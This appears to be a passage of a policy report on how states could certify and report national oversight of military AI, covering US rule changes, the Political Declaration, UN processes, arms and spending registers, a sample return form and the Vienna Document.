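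The government has a serious argument that an army cannot let a supplier switch off a model it depends on in wartime, and that elected leaders have a better claim than a company to decide how the army fights. But the phrase "any lawful use" does not specify who decides what is lawful. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, lists the company, the executive, the courts and Congress as candidates and concludes that NSPM-11 does not settle which of them decides.

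If the United States had cited Anthropic's limits as evidence of restraint in a certificate at the end of 2025, that evidence would have disappeared within months, even though no law had changed. NSPM-11's rule on suppliers makes such evidence harder to offer in future, because a certificate can't rely on a company's power to block a forbidden use if the government denies the company that power. A supplier might still keep records of how the army used its model, since doing so wouldn't disable anything, but it would need the government's permission to show them to anyone.

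### The 2027 defence bill and the test office

Congress could make some of the rules harder to change. According to Liang, the version of the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026 would write into law the directive's review process and the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

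These requirements are useful because a reviewer can test whether a stop button works or a log exists, but they do not define good judgment. According to a Just Security comparison of the Senate bills that led up to this text, none of them establishes how much time, information and independence an operator needs. Two of those bills contain tests that would suit a certificate better. Senator Slotkin's would require AI systems used in attacks to have error rates no higher than those of trained people, which gives a figure to report. Senator Schiff's would require tests in conditions that realistically include civilians, which might reveal faults that endanger other people more than they endanger the army.

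The committee's bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. According to NOTUS, the Pentagon would have to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. A rival could use published totals to check whether the oversight system catches any mistakes, although a state with thorough records would at first look worse than one that kept none.

The bill would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not prohibit AI in nuclear targeting, though a separate bill by Senator Gillibrand would. The prohibition is about as narrow as the sentence Biden and Xi agreed to in Lima, but it would bind the Pentagon by law.

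The House committee's version would require less of the Pentagon, which would have to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind but could decide most of them itself. A new text dated 8 December 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. The bill was not yet law on that date, so a certificate could not cite any of the provisions above. A drafter should check each provision against the final act, because negotiators often drop or weaken what a committee proposed.

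The Senate committee would also give more work to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, but according to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds. Congress had not settled the matter by early December. The Senate's defence spending bill was still a committee draft in mid-November (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026)), and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) proposed to extend stopgap funding to 19 March 2027. Stopgap laws usually keep spending near the previous year's level, so the cut has probably not taken effect.

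If it does, a certificate could still truthfully state that an office outside the armed services evaluates major weapons. But if each evaluation costs the same as before, an office that completed 30 a year would complete 10. The certificate should therefore give the office's budget, staff size and number of completed evaluations.

### Writing a certificate that can survive a change of government

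The state should have to give notice when the rules change. Advance notice would be best, but 30 days' warning of NSPM-11 would have meant announcing it on 6 May, and few governments will reveal a president's decision before the president has signed it. A more realistic clause would require notice within seven days of a change and suspend the affected sentence of the certificate from the day the change takes effect. The duty should cover the repeal or replacement of a rule, the transfer of review powers to another office and any large cut in a reviewing office's budget. Notice matters more for a state that keeps such orders secret than for the United States, which published NSPM-11, but a secretive state could also break the notice rule without anyone finding out.

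An expiry date limits how long a certificate can stay false if nobody reports a change. Suppose the United States had renewed its certificate on 31 December 2025 for one year, with no duty to report changes. The false sentence about the framework would have remained from 5 June until the end of 2026, almost seven months. With renewal every six months, it would have remained for 25 days. That is partly luck, because if a change could come at any time, the false sentence would remain for half the certificate's term on average. Individual rules can also expire. Human Rights Watch notes that the 2023 directive is valid only for a limited period, so a certificate should list the end date of every rule it cites.

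Each claim should also be listed with its legal basis and who can change that basis. Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with one signature. But the Senate committee's provisions had been public for six months and were still not law, so a rival watching Congress has time to see a change coming. Opponents of a statutory rule also get a regular chance to repeal it, because the annual defence act is, as *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes it, one of the few bills Congress must pass every year.

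A statute can also depend on a weaker rule. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* explains that the 2025 defence act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about waivers of Directive 3000.09. If an updated directive dropped senior review, the Pentagon would have no review to waive and could obey the law by reporting nothing. Writing the review into law, as the Senate committee proposes, would solve this problem.

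The certificate should quote the operative sentence of each rule, with its paragraph number and date, and the office that maintains the rule should confirm the quotation. Readers would then notice if an official replaced "appropriate levels of human judgment" with "a human in the loop".

Classified rules need an unclassified summary. Biden's memorandum had a secret annex and Trump ordered another, so a foreign reader cannot know whether either annex contradicts the public text. The state could certify that "nothing in the annex permits a use of AI that the public rules forbid". If the annex does permit such uses, the state could certify how many exceptions it contains and which public rules they affect, without describing the exceptions.

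## National implementation of the Political Declaration on military AI

Governments have tried something close to the weakest form of certified national oversight. In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the United States issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise to apply a common list of measures to their own military AI and to release information on how they do so. No international body receives or checks that information. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the Declaration by late 2024, but the process stopped a few months later.

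### What endorsers promised

The Declaration is a political statement, not a treaty, so it creates no new legal obligations. The final text, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), lists ten measures that states "should" implement.

| | What a state should do | What the text leaves to the state |
|---|---|---|
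| **A** | Ensure that its armed forces adopt and implement the principles | Whether to use a law, an order or a policy paper |
| **B** | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep its use of AI within international law, and consider using AI to protect civilians | Whether to hold legal reviews, which are only an example |
| **C** | Have senior officials oversee AI with high-consequence applications, including weapons | Who is senior and which applications count |
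| **D** | Take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias | How much bias is acceptable |
| **E** | Ensure that staff exercise appropriate care | What care is appropriate |
| **F** | Use methods, data and documents that its own defence staff can audit | Whether anyone carries out an audit |
| **G** | Train the people who use or approve AI, partly so that they do not trust it too readily | The content and length of the training |
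| **H** | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | How narrow those uses are |
| **I** | Test systems rigorously throughout their lives, and check that those that keep learning have not lost critical safety features | The pass mark |
| **J** | Have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system | Which safeguards to use, since deactivation is only an example |

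The Declaration's provisions concern safety practices, and several resemble the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It calls for "a responsible human chain of command and control", which nearly every army would say it has, but does not require a person to approve each attack. The first version, from February 2023, included a clause on human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

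Endorsers also promised to "make public their commitment" and to "release appropriate information regarding their implementation". The text does not specify what information is appropriate, when a state should release it or who should receive it. A state could therefore keep this promise by posting a short policy paper on its defence ministry's website. Even the clause on warships in the 1972 dumping convention is firmer, because it names the organisation that states must inform.

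### Who endorsed it

The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) announced that the United States and 45 other states were launching implementation in November 2023. The total reached 54 by March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the deputy secretary of defense put the total at close to 60 in late October 2024.

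Wang noted at the launch, in *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China*, that China had not joined. India, Israel, Russia and Ukraine were also missing from the first list of endorsing states, though some may have joined later. The Declaration therefore never tested whether the United States, China and Russia would accept one another's statements about military AI.

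The number of endorsers is also a poor measure of how demanding the commitment is. Iceland, which has no army, was among the first to endorse, and a promise to test military AI required nothing of it. The endorsements of Britain, France, Japan and South Korea mean more because these states have capable armed forces and are developing military AI.

### The 2024 plenary and its working groups

The endorsers held their first plenary near Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. Akin Gump counts 161 participants from 60 countries. Of these countries, 46 had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). The agenda drew heavily on the Pentagon's approach to AI.

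The plenary set up three working groups, which divided nine of the ten measures between them:

- Assurance, led by the United States and Bahrain, took well-defined uses, testing and safeguards against failure (H to J).
- Accountability, led by Canada and Portugal, took appropriate care, auditable documents and training (E to G).
- Oversight, led by Austria, took legal reviews, senior officials and unintended bias (B to D).

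The groups were to work for about a year and then report to a second plenary. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the Declaration must not be "just a piece of paper" and that the aim was to help states meet its standards. The most concrete tool was the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of online materials for officials who build or buy AI. Its chief architect, Matthew Kuan Johnson, hoped governments would move from principles to tests and metrics, so that "you can actually demonstrate how you are following the principles".

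A certificate would need metrics of this kind, but the Declaration's implementation process was designed to help states improve, and nobody was responsible for checking whether they had. UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* describes a UN side event that presented implementation as expert exchanges, shared best practices and training. Mallory Stewart, the US State Department official in charge of arms control, saw an advantage in letting governments discuss their difficulties privately. An official may well be franker about a failed test in a private meeting than in a published report. However, rivals that had not endorsed the Declaration did not attend these talks and learned nothing from them.

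### How the process stopped

The second plenary was due in 2025. The process stopped with the change to the Trump administration that January, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. In July 2026, Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* still described the American effort as suspended. Neither article reports that the United States has withdrawn its endorsement, so it may still be formally committed to all ten measures.

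Other American policy has moved away from the Declaration. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, as Just Security points out, and calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". In June 2026, Trump rescinded the October 2024 framework, which had required American military AI to adhere to the Declaration. The directive on autonomous weapons still addresses some of the same subjects, at least in its last public version.

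Other endorsers could have kept the working groups going, since four of the five governments leading them were not American. Neither article mentions any meetings after the United States stopped. This suggests that the process depended on one sponsor, and that no independent secretariat was collecting reports or reminding states when theirs were late. Foreign readers also had no formal way to learn that the process had stopped, so a state could still have cited its endorsement in 2026 as if the working groups were active.

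### The rules of four other endorsers

The Declaration left implementation to national rules, and some governments have published theirs. The comparison below covers British, French, Japanese and South Korean rules on legal review, senior oversight, testing and the ability to disengage a system.

Legal review is the firmest of these measures because all four states were legally bound to review new weapons long before they endorsed the Declaration. They are parties to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and Article 36 requires them to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. But they need not publish the reviews, and governments may disagree on whether the duty covers software that only recommends targets.

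Britain has the fullest rules of the four. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936, a directive on the use of AI across the department. It requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and it requires higher-level approval for riskier projects and testing throughout a system's life. Britain has also published an account of how its military lawyers review weapons.

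France has set out its position mainly in statements of principle. In 2021 its Defence Ethics Committee published an opinion that rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones under conditions. The committee advises the minister and has no power to stop a weapon.

Japan's defence ministry published guidelines in June 2025 for research and development on equipment that uses AI. Officials sort projects by risk, and the riskier ones go through a legal and policy review and a technical review. The ministry will not develop lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement. The guidelines cover only development, so a drone that Japan buys abroad may not go through the same steps.

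South Korea has less on the public record, at least in English, although it co-hosted a summit on military AI and co-sponsors the UN resolutions on the subject. Its general AI law, in force since January 2026, exempts AI used solely for defence or national security.

| | Legal review | Senior oversight | Testing | Ability to disengage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | Published rule: treaty and an account of the process | Published rule: responsible officers and escalation | Published rule: tests throughout a system's life | General principle, adopted with NATO in 2021 |
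| **France** | Published rule: treaty | General principle: published advice to the minister | Little public detail specific to AI | General principle, adopted with NATO in 2021 |
| **Japan** | Published rule: treaty and 2025 guidelines | Published rule: ministry review of riskier projects | Published rule: technical review | General principle: human involvement and safety |
| **South Korea** | Published rule: treaty | Little public detail | Little public detail | General principle: the Declaration itself |

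A foreign reader can therefore point to a published rule in eight of the sixteen cells. None of these documents shows how well its rule works. For example, a reader can learn from the British directive that a risky project needs higher approval, but not how many projects officials have sent back.

It is also unclear how much the Declaration influenced these rules. The British directive and the Japanese guidelines appeared after both countries had endorsed it. Japan published its guidelines after the American-led process had stopped, which shows that domestic work can continue without international meetings. But both ministries had their own reasons to set rules for AI and might have published the same documents without the Declaration.

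### Summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands started the REAIM summits, which bring together governments, companies and researchers. The United States announced the Declaration at the first summit, held in The Hague in 2023. The second, held in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action endorsed by more than 60 states, but not by China.

The Blueprint, excerpted in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, encourages effective legal reviews and commits states to further discussion of measures such as "robust national oversight mechanisms" and rigorous testing. A state can fulfil that commitment without having any oversight, so the Blueprint gives a certifier even less to check than the Declaration does.

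The organisers of the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, wanted a text that dealt more with implementation, but support fell. Only 35 of the 85 states present signed on the day, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. The total later rose to 40 (RSIS, 2026). The United States and China declined to sign, and Russia was absent because the organisers had not invited it after its invasion of Ukraine.

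The fall does not necessarily mean that 20 governments had turned against oversight. In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) reports delegates saying that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* argues that states find it hard to endorse principles that the great powers might oppose. RSIS adds that some observers blame competition from the parallel UN process, but still considers the low number concerning.

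These explanations also limit what anyone can learn from whether a state signs. If a state withholds its signature to avoid offending Washington, its refusal is weak evidence about its weapons. In the earlier example, a refusal to certify was strong evidence of non-compliance because only non-compliant states refused. That assumption does not hold when honest states have diplomatic reasons to refuse. Kenya plans to host the next summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

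### Consultations at the United Nations

The UN process is open to every state, but so far it has collected opinions about military AI rather than reports on national practice. In December 2024, a General Assembly resolution asked the Secretary-General to gather views. Bruun and colleagues count submissions from 31 of the UN's 193 member states, fewer than one in six, even though states were asked only for opinions and did not have to disclose any facts. In a similar exercise on autonomous weapons in 2024, 73 states made submissions.

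The December 2025 resolution provided for three days of informal exchanges on the Secretary-General's report. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs was to write a factual summary of the discussion, which falls well short of assessing what states do. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution but voted against this one. It warned of "creating a global governance regime" in its explanation, quoted in Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

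The exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, but reached no consensus. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure.

Most states at the meeting wanted a permanent UN process, and Just Security reports that several wanted it to focus on specific topics such as confidence-building measures. China supported a new process. Russia said it could accept one that worked by consensus and included all the big powers, and it proposed the UN Disarmament Commission as the forum. Any single state can block a decision there, and American opposition had already kept the commission from meeting formally in 2026.

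The voting rule would affect any future reporting duty. A large group of states could adopt a detailed reporting form by majority vote, but the United States and Russia would probably not fill it in. They might take part if the form required consensus, but either could then remove any question it did not want to answer.

On 30 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a third resolution, with 171 states in favour. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI (Uyen Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). Separate talks on autonomous weapons will continue until 2028. These talks work by consensus, and a proposal by seven countries to begin negotiating rules failed in November, the Associated Press reported.

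| Text | What it seeks from states | What happens to the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | "Appropriate" information on implementation | Each state publishes what it chooses |
| Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | Further discussion of oversight and testing | No reports to collect |
| UN resolution, 2024 | Views on opportunities and challenges | The Secretary-General summarised them |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Views on the Secretary-General's report | UN officials summarise the discussion |
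| UN resolution, 2026 | Participation in a "structured dialogue" | Not yet clear |

### Failures, refusals and waivers

The best evidence that national oversight works would be a report that it had stopped something or caught a mistake. The published accounts of the plenary, the summits and the Geneva exchanges contain no example of a state reporting a failed system, a refused weapon or a waiver. Some states may have reported such cases in closed sessions or in national documents not covered by these accounts. But neither the Declaration nor the UN resolutions specifically called for such reports, so states that did not make them broke no commitment.

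The silence is still informative. Suppose only 20 of the endorsers reviewed military AI systems, each reviewed two a year, and reviewers refused one system in twenty. Over three years there would be 120 reviews and about six refusals, and the chance of no refusals would be about 0.2%. If no state has reported a refusal, either states are not disclosing their refusals or their reviewers refuse far less often than one time in twenty. A foreign reader cannot tell which, and the second would be much more worrying.

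The few public facts about how states apply their rules came from outside the Declaration's process. In 2019 a journalist's question led the Pentagon to disclose that no weapon had yet needed senior review, and Congress had to pass a law to get yearly lists of weapons that officials approved or refused. Both requests were for specific facts, whereas the Declaration called only for "appropriate information", so the states that responded could publish their rules and leave out the results.

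## Designing the report: lessons from UN arms and spending returns

The Political Declaration let each state decide what information to release. Two older UN systems, the Register of Conventional Arms and the Report on Military Expenditures, ask every member state for specific figures each year. Both are voluntary and involve no inspections. Anyone designing a similar return on the oversight of military AI can draw on decades of these returns.

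### The Register of Conventional Arms

The League of Nations debated an international arms register in the 1920s, but governments agreed on one only after the Gulf War of 1990–91 convinced them that large build-ups of weapons could help cause wars. The General Assembly created the UN Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991 by 150 votes to none, with 2 abstentions (Wezeman, George and Wezeman 2024, *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia*). The first returns, filed in 1993, covered 1992.

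By 31 May each year, a state reports how many weapons it exported to and imported from each country in the previous year. The report covers seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft (including armed drones), attack helicopters, warships, and missiles and their launchers. Physical thresholds settle many doubtful cases. A battle tank, for example, weighs at least 16.5 tons and has a gun with a calibre of at least 75 millimetres. A state that imports 10 tanks of one type and 15 of another from the same supplier need only report 25 tanks, though many states add a description.

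A state with no transfers should file a nil return, so that readers can tell it apart from a state that didn't report. A state that expects no transfers for some time can file one nil return that lasts three years. States may also report their transfers of small arms, the weapons they hold and the weapons they buy from their own industry. Because the last two are optional, a country that builds its own tanks can file an acceptable return without mentioning those tanks.

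*Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (Wezeman 2019) shows that participation in the register peaked at about 125 states for 2001 and had fallen to 45 for 2016. It has since partly recovered. The UN's disarmament office counted 71 returns in 2024 and 75 in 2025, still under 40% of the UN's 193 members (UNODA 2026).

Large exporters report much more reliably than large importers. Nine of the ten largest exporters filed returns for 2017, including the United States, Russia, China and France, but only three of the ten largest importers did. Only one of the 15 Middle Eastern states reported. As of 2015, Saudi Arabia had never filed a return, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

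### The report on military spending

The General Assembly introduced the spending report in 1980, originally as a step towards agreed cuts in military budgets. Returns are due by 30 April. The standardized form is a grid that divides spending by purpose (such as personnel, operations, procurement and research) and by branch of the armed forces. It includes a row for nuclear warheads. A state can instead use a simplified form, give a single total or file a nil return.

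About 80 states reported in the early 2000s and fewer than 50 in the late 2010s. UNODA (2026) counted 58 returns in 2024 and 66 in 2025.

Most of the largest military spenders are missing from the United Nations' 2025 list of spending returns. *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (United Nations, 2025) lists the 62 states that had reported by that July. The list includes seven of the 15 largest spenders named by SIPRI (2026): Germany, France, Japan, Israel, Italy, South Korea and Spain. The other eight (the United States, China, Russia, India, Britain, Ukraine, Saudi Arabia and Poland) together accounted for 65% of world military spending in 2025. Some of these eight have reported in other years, and a few more returns arrived after July.

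### Checking one state's return against another's

The UN asks both the exporter and the importer to report each transfer to the Register, so readers can compare the two returns without an inspection.

Exporters' and importers' returns often disagree. Hungary reported importing 100 T-72 tanks from Belarus in 1996, but Belarus reported no exports to Hungary, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. For 2017, Wezeman found 81 entries in exporters' returns for transfers to countries that had also filed returns. Only 20 matched an entry by the importer, even when figures that differed by up to a quarter were counted as a match. An earlier SIPRI comparison covered 50 cases in which both countries had filed returns. The figures agreed exactly in 5 cases and differed in 6, and in the other 39 one country had left out the transfer.

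Most of these mismatches probably come from differences in reporting rather than lying. The two governments may interpret a category differently or count the delivery in different years. The United States does not count leased weapons as transfers, but the countries that lease them often do. About a quarter of the export entries for 2017 did not belong in the Register, including some for museum pieces.

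So many honest mismatches make it hard to spot a dishonest one. Suppose one entry in ten is deliberately false and false entries never match. If 75% of honest entries also fail to match, as in the 2017 data, a mismatch raises the probability that an entry is false from 10% to only 13%. If clearer definitions cut that 75% to 10%, a mismatch would raise the probability to 53%. Careful rules about what to count, and when, could therefore make double reporting much more useful.

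Double reporting can also reveal what a state has withheld. Australia entered "Not declared" for the number of missiles and launchers it had received from the United States in 2017, but the American return listed four. In the same year, exporters named 86 countries as recipients, of which 53 had filed no return and another 15 had filed nil returns for imports.

Comparing exporters' and importers' returns fails when both sides leave a transfer out. Russia's delivery of at least four modernised T-72 tanks to Belarus was public knowledge by mid-2017, but neither country reported it to the Register. Perfect agreement can also be suspicious, because it sometimes means the two governments agreed on their figures beforehand, as the Acronym Institute notes.

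Companies can also serve as a second source. Britain reported exporting 8 Typhoon combat aircraft in 2014, while the manufacturer, BAE Systems, reported delivering 11 to Saudi Arabia. The British government explained that it reports a yearly average based on export licences rather than actual deliveries. Saudi Arabia filed no return, so readers might not have noticed the difference without the company's figure.

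### Official spending and independent estimates

Unlike arms transfers, which both exporter and importer can report, military spending is reported by only one country, so the main check comes from independent researchers. Australia reported military spending of A$61.0 billion for 2024, or about US$40 billion at that year's average exchange rate, while SIPRI estimated about US$34 billion. The Australian total includes A$9.9 billion for military pensions. Without them, it almost exactly matches SIPRI's estimate, so the gap probably comes from different treatment of pensions.

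Kuwait filed a nil return in 2025, although it has an army, a navy and an air force, and SIPRI puts its military spending at several billion dollars a year. Someone may have chosen the wrong form. If a reporting system accepts such a return without any follow-up, its readers can't tell whether the return is a mistake or a false statement.

Official defence budgets can leave out a good deal of military spending. Common omissions include paramilitary forces, weapons bought with oil revenue or special funds, and military research paid for by a civilian ministry. SIPRI tries to add such items, and its figures for China, Russia, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia are estimates. The researcher Aude Fleurant reported for the Forum on the Arms Trade that SIPRI had also found discrepancies between official reports from the same country.

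Spending would be an even worse measure of military AI. An intelligence agency may pay for a model that the army uses, and a single cloud computing contract may cover both payroll software and target selection.

The totals in a return provide a small check on its figures. In Albania's return for 2024, the air force's subtotal for procurement and construction is a dash. Subtracting the other entries from the row total gives 3.24 billion leks, and doing the same with the column total gives the same answer. A reader can therefore fill in a missing figure, though this does not prove that the money was spent as described. A state with something to hide must also make every total consistent with the false figure.

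### Why states stop reporting

Participation may be low partly because returns take effort to prepare. Officials in South East Asia told Wezeman and colleagues that they had too little time between the UN's request, usually in February, and the deadline in May. Several agencies had to agree on the figures, and the staff who knew how to prepare the return often moved to other jobs.

The effort of filing cannot fully explain why states don't report. The United Nations reports that the share of Register returns filed online rose from 20% in 2012 to 85% in 2018, yet participation fell over much of that period. Eighteen UN members sent no return to the Register for 2017 even though they had reported that year's transfers under the Arms Trade Treaty, whose reports contain almost the same data. States can now tick a box to pass their treaty report on to the UN. According to the Arms Trade Treaty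 secretariat, the UN received 39 of the 72 treaty reports for 2024 in this way.

Some governments may doubt that reporting is worthwhile, because a state that reports when its neighbours do not gives them information about its weapons and gets none back. The Register also reveals more about countries that import weapons than about those that make their own. However, the South East Asian officials did not think this imbalance damaged the Register's wider purpose, so it may matter less than critics suppose.

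The UN also does not penalise states that ignore its reminders to report, or investigate returns that contradict each other. A legal duty to report appears to help. By March 2019, 61% of the states obliged to report under the Arms Trade Treaty for 2017 had done so, compared with 25% of UN members for the Register. Part of this difference must come from the kind of state that joins the treaty. Even among states with a legal duty, 39% had still not reported ten months after the deadline.

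Low participation is not inevitable, since a record 113 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention filed their yearly reports in 2024.

### What the returns still achieve

Defenders of the Register argue that it has set a standard for other agreements. The Arms Control Association's *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* notes that European security exchanges, an inter-American convention and the Arms Trade Treaty all adopted the Register's categories. A reporting form can therefore shape later treaties even if few states fill it in at first.

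The returns also help researchers. UNODA estimates that the Register captures about 90% of the volume of the global arms trade, because the main exporters report fairly consistently. France's return for 2017 listed more than 600 armoured vehicles sent to nine countries and gave numbers that had not been public before. An official figure is useful even when the press has already reported the transfer, because the government can no longer deny it.

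These benefits depend on exporters, who report other countries' weapons as well as their own. An AI oversight return would mostly cover what a state does at home, so much more of the information would be lost if the most important states did not file one.

### Rules for an AI oversight return

States should report counts in the return rather than written descriptions. In its return to the Register for 2013, Qatar stated only that it was "not seeking to stockpile weapons in quantities surplus to its needs". Other sources showed that it was planning its largest arms purchases to date. Nobody could compare Qatar's statement with a supplier's figures. A long description of a country's commitment to responsible AI would be just as hard to check.

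An AI return should classify systems by what they can do. The UN Register of Conventional Arms counts an armed drone the same way whether or not it can choose its own targets, so it provides almost no information about AI. If an AI return let states classify drones by intended use, a state could leave out every drone that can choose its own targets but is required by policy to leave that choice to an operator.

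The categories should also be hard but not impossible to change. The Register's definitions have stayed much the same since 1991, and Russia told a UN committee in October 2025 that it was sceptical of attempts to widen them, according to a United Nations transcript. Because software changes faster than tanks, the agreement could schedule a review every three years. States could be required to report under both the old and new categories for one year after any change, so that readers can still compare the figures.

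A nil return should last for only one year. A three-year nil return suits a country that does not expect to import a warship, but a software update could give an existing drone new abilities overnight.

The international body should publish every return in a single archive, with dated corrections. For 2017, four states filed their Register returns in a database that the UN had discontinued, and the annual report omitted those returns by mistake. A reader could have concluded that these states had refused to report.

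Each return also needs a named official to certify it. The UN asks states for a point of contact, but that person might only answer questions about the form. The certifying official should have access to the classified programs and the authority to correct the figures.

### Figures that a second reporter could check

Some of the figures in an AI return would have a natural second reporter.

| Figure | Possible second reporter | Main weakness |
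|---|---|---|
| Armed drones bought abroad | The supplier's government | An update after delivery may add autonomy |
| AI models bought from a foreign company | The company or its government | The contract may forbid disclosure, and a sale does not show how the army uses the model |
| Tests held jointly with an ally | The ally | Both may prefer to hide a failure |
| Armed drones that strayed across a border | The neighbour | It may see the drone but not the cause |
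| Waivers and refusals | The legislature or national auditor | Both belong to the same state and may lack access |
| Failures in training at home | None outside the state | Only a leak would reveal an omission |
| Software that the military wrote for itself | None outside the state | Only a leak or foreign intelligence would reveal an omission |

The second reporter should be as independent as possible. A supplier that wants more contracts has a reason to repeat its customer's figure, and so does an ally that depends on that state for protection. A neighbour with a border dispute has a reason to exaggerate the figure.

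The most capable military powers will probably build much of their AI at home or buy it from their own companies. Double reporting would therefore work less well for these rivals, who worry each other most, than for states that import their systems.

### A sample form

The form below fits on one page. Its entries are invented, for an imaginary State A.

**Annual return on national oversight of military AI**

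| | |
|---|---|
| **State and period** | State A, 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| **Due date and type** | 31 May 2028; full return (the alternative is a nil return) |
| **Official who vouches for the return** | Name, post and contact details |
| **Rules in force** | Title, date and paragraph of each; one changed since the last return |
| **Reviewing staff outside the programs** | 22 full-time posts |

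| Number of systems | A. Weapons able to select and attack targets | B. Software that recommends targets | C. Cyber tools able to act without approval | D. Software that warns of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Under review on 1 January | 3 | 1 | W | 0 |
| 2. Reviews opened | 9 | 5 | W | 1 |
| 3. Approved | 7 | 4 | W | 1 |
| 4. Refused | 1 | 0 | W | 0 |
| 5. Withdrawn by the program | 2 | 0 | W | 0 |
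| 6. Under review on 31 December | 2 | 2 | W | 0 |
| 7. In service but exempt from review | 14 | 3 | W | 0 |
| 8. In service under a waiver | 1 | 0 | W | 0 |
| 9. Received from abroad (list suppliers and delivery dates) | 4 | 1 | W | 0 |
| 10. Failures and near misses (number of events) | 6 | 2 | W | 1 |

*Statement: "This return covers every system in categories A to D held by any part of the government, including the intelligence agencies. W means that we hold such systems, or may hold them, and are withholding the number."*

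Lines 1 and 2 must add up to the same total as lines 3 to 6. In category A, for example, both totals are 12. Line 6 must also match line 1 of the next year's return. A state could invent figures that meet both conditions, but it would have to keep them consistent for years, and its officials would have to remember them when answering questions.

Each named version of a system counts once, and a new version counts again only if the rules require a new review. Otherwise, a state could make its reviewers appear to do more work by splitting one drone program into ten small approvals. Systems leased from abroad count as received, on the date they arrive.

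The form has no column for totals across categories. If it had one, a reader could work out the number of cyber tools by subtraction, so State A would probably withhold the totals as well.

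## Adding visits: the Vienna Document

Readers of the UN returns can only compare one government's figures with another's. European states went further and agreed to let foreign officers visit some of the units they report. The *Vienna Document 2011* (2011) sets out the rules. It is a politically binding agreement, but not a treaty, among the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include the United States, Canada and Russia. It grew out of Cold War measures to give warning of a surprise attack. In Russia, it covers only the territory west of the Urals.

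### The rules in numbers

By 15 December each year, every state sends the others a list of its land and air combat forces, down to the level of a brigade or regiment. The list gives each unit's location, authorised number of personnel and major weapons, such as tanks and combat aircraft. Other states can then use the following measures.

| Measure | When it applies | What other states get |
|---|---|---|
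| **Notice of an exercise** | At least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | Details at least 42 days in advance |
| **Observation of an exercise** | At least 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | An invitation to send observers |
| **Inspection of an area** | On request, with at least 36 hours' notice; a state must accept three a year | Up to four inspectors for 48 hours |
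| **Evaluation visit to a declared unit** | On request, with at least five days' notice; a state must accept one a year for every 60 units it reports, up to 15 | Up to 12 hours with the unit |
| **Request for an explanation** | Unusual, unscheduled military activity that worries another state | A reply within 48 hours, then meetings if the reply is not enough |

During an evaluation visit, the commander must brief the visitors on the unit's personnel and major weapons. The host can choose whether to show them the weapons, and it can keep them away from sensitive places and equipment. During an area inspection, inspectors can travel through the area by land or air with cameras and binoculars. The host can close sensitive sites and need not let inspectors inside vehicles or aircraft, but it is supposed to keep the closed areas too small to hide an exercise. After either kind of visit, the visitors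 report to all the member states.

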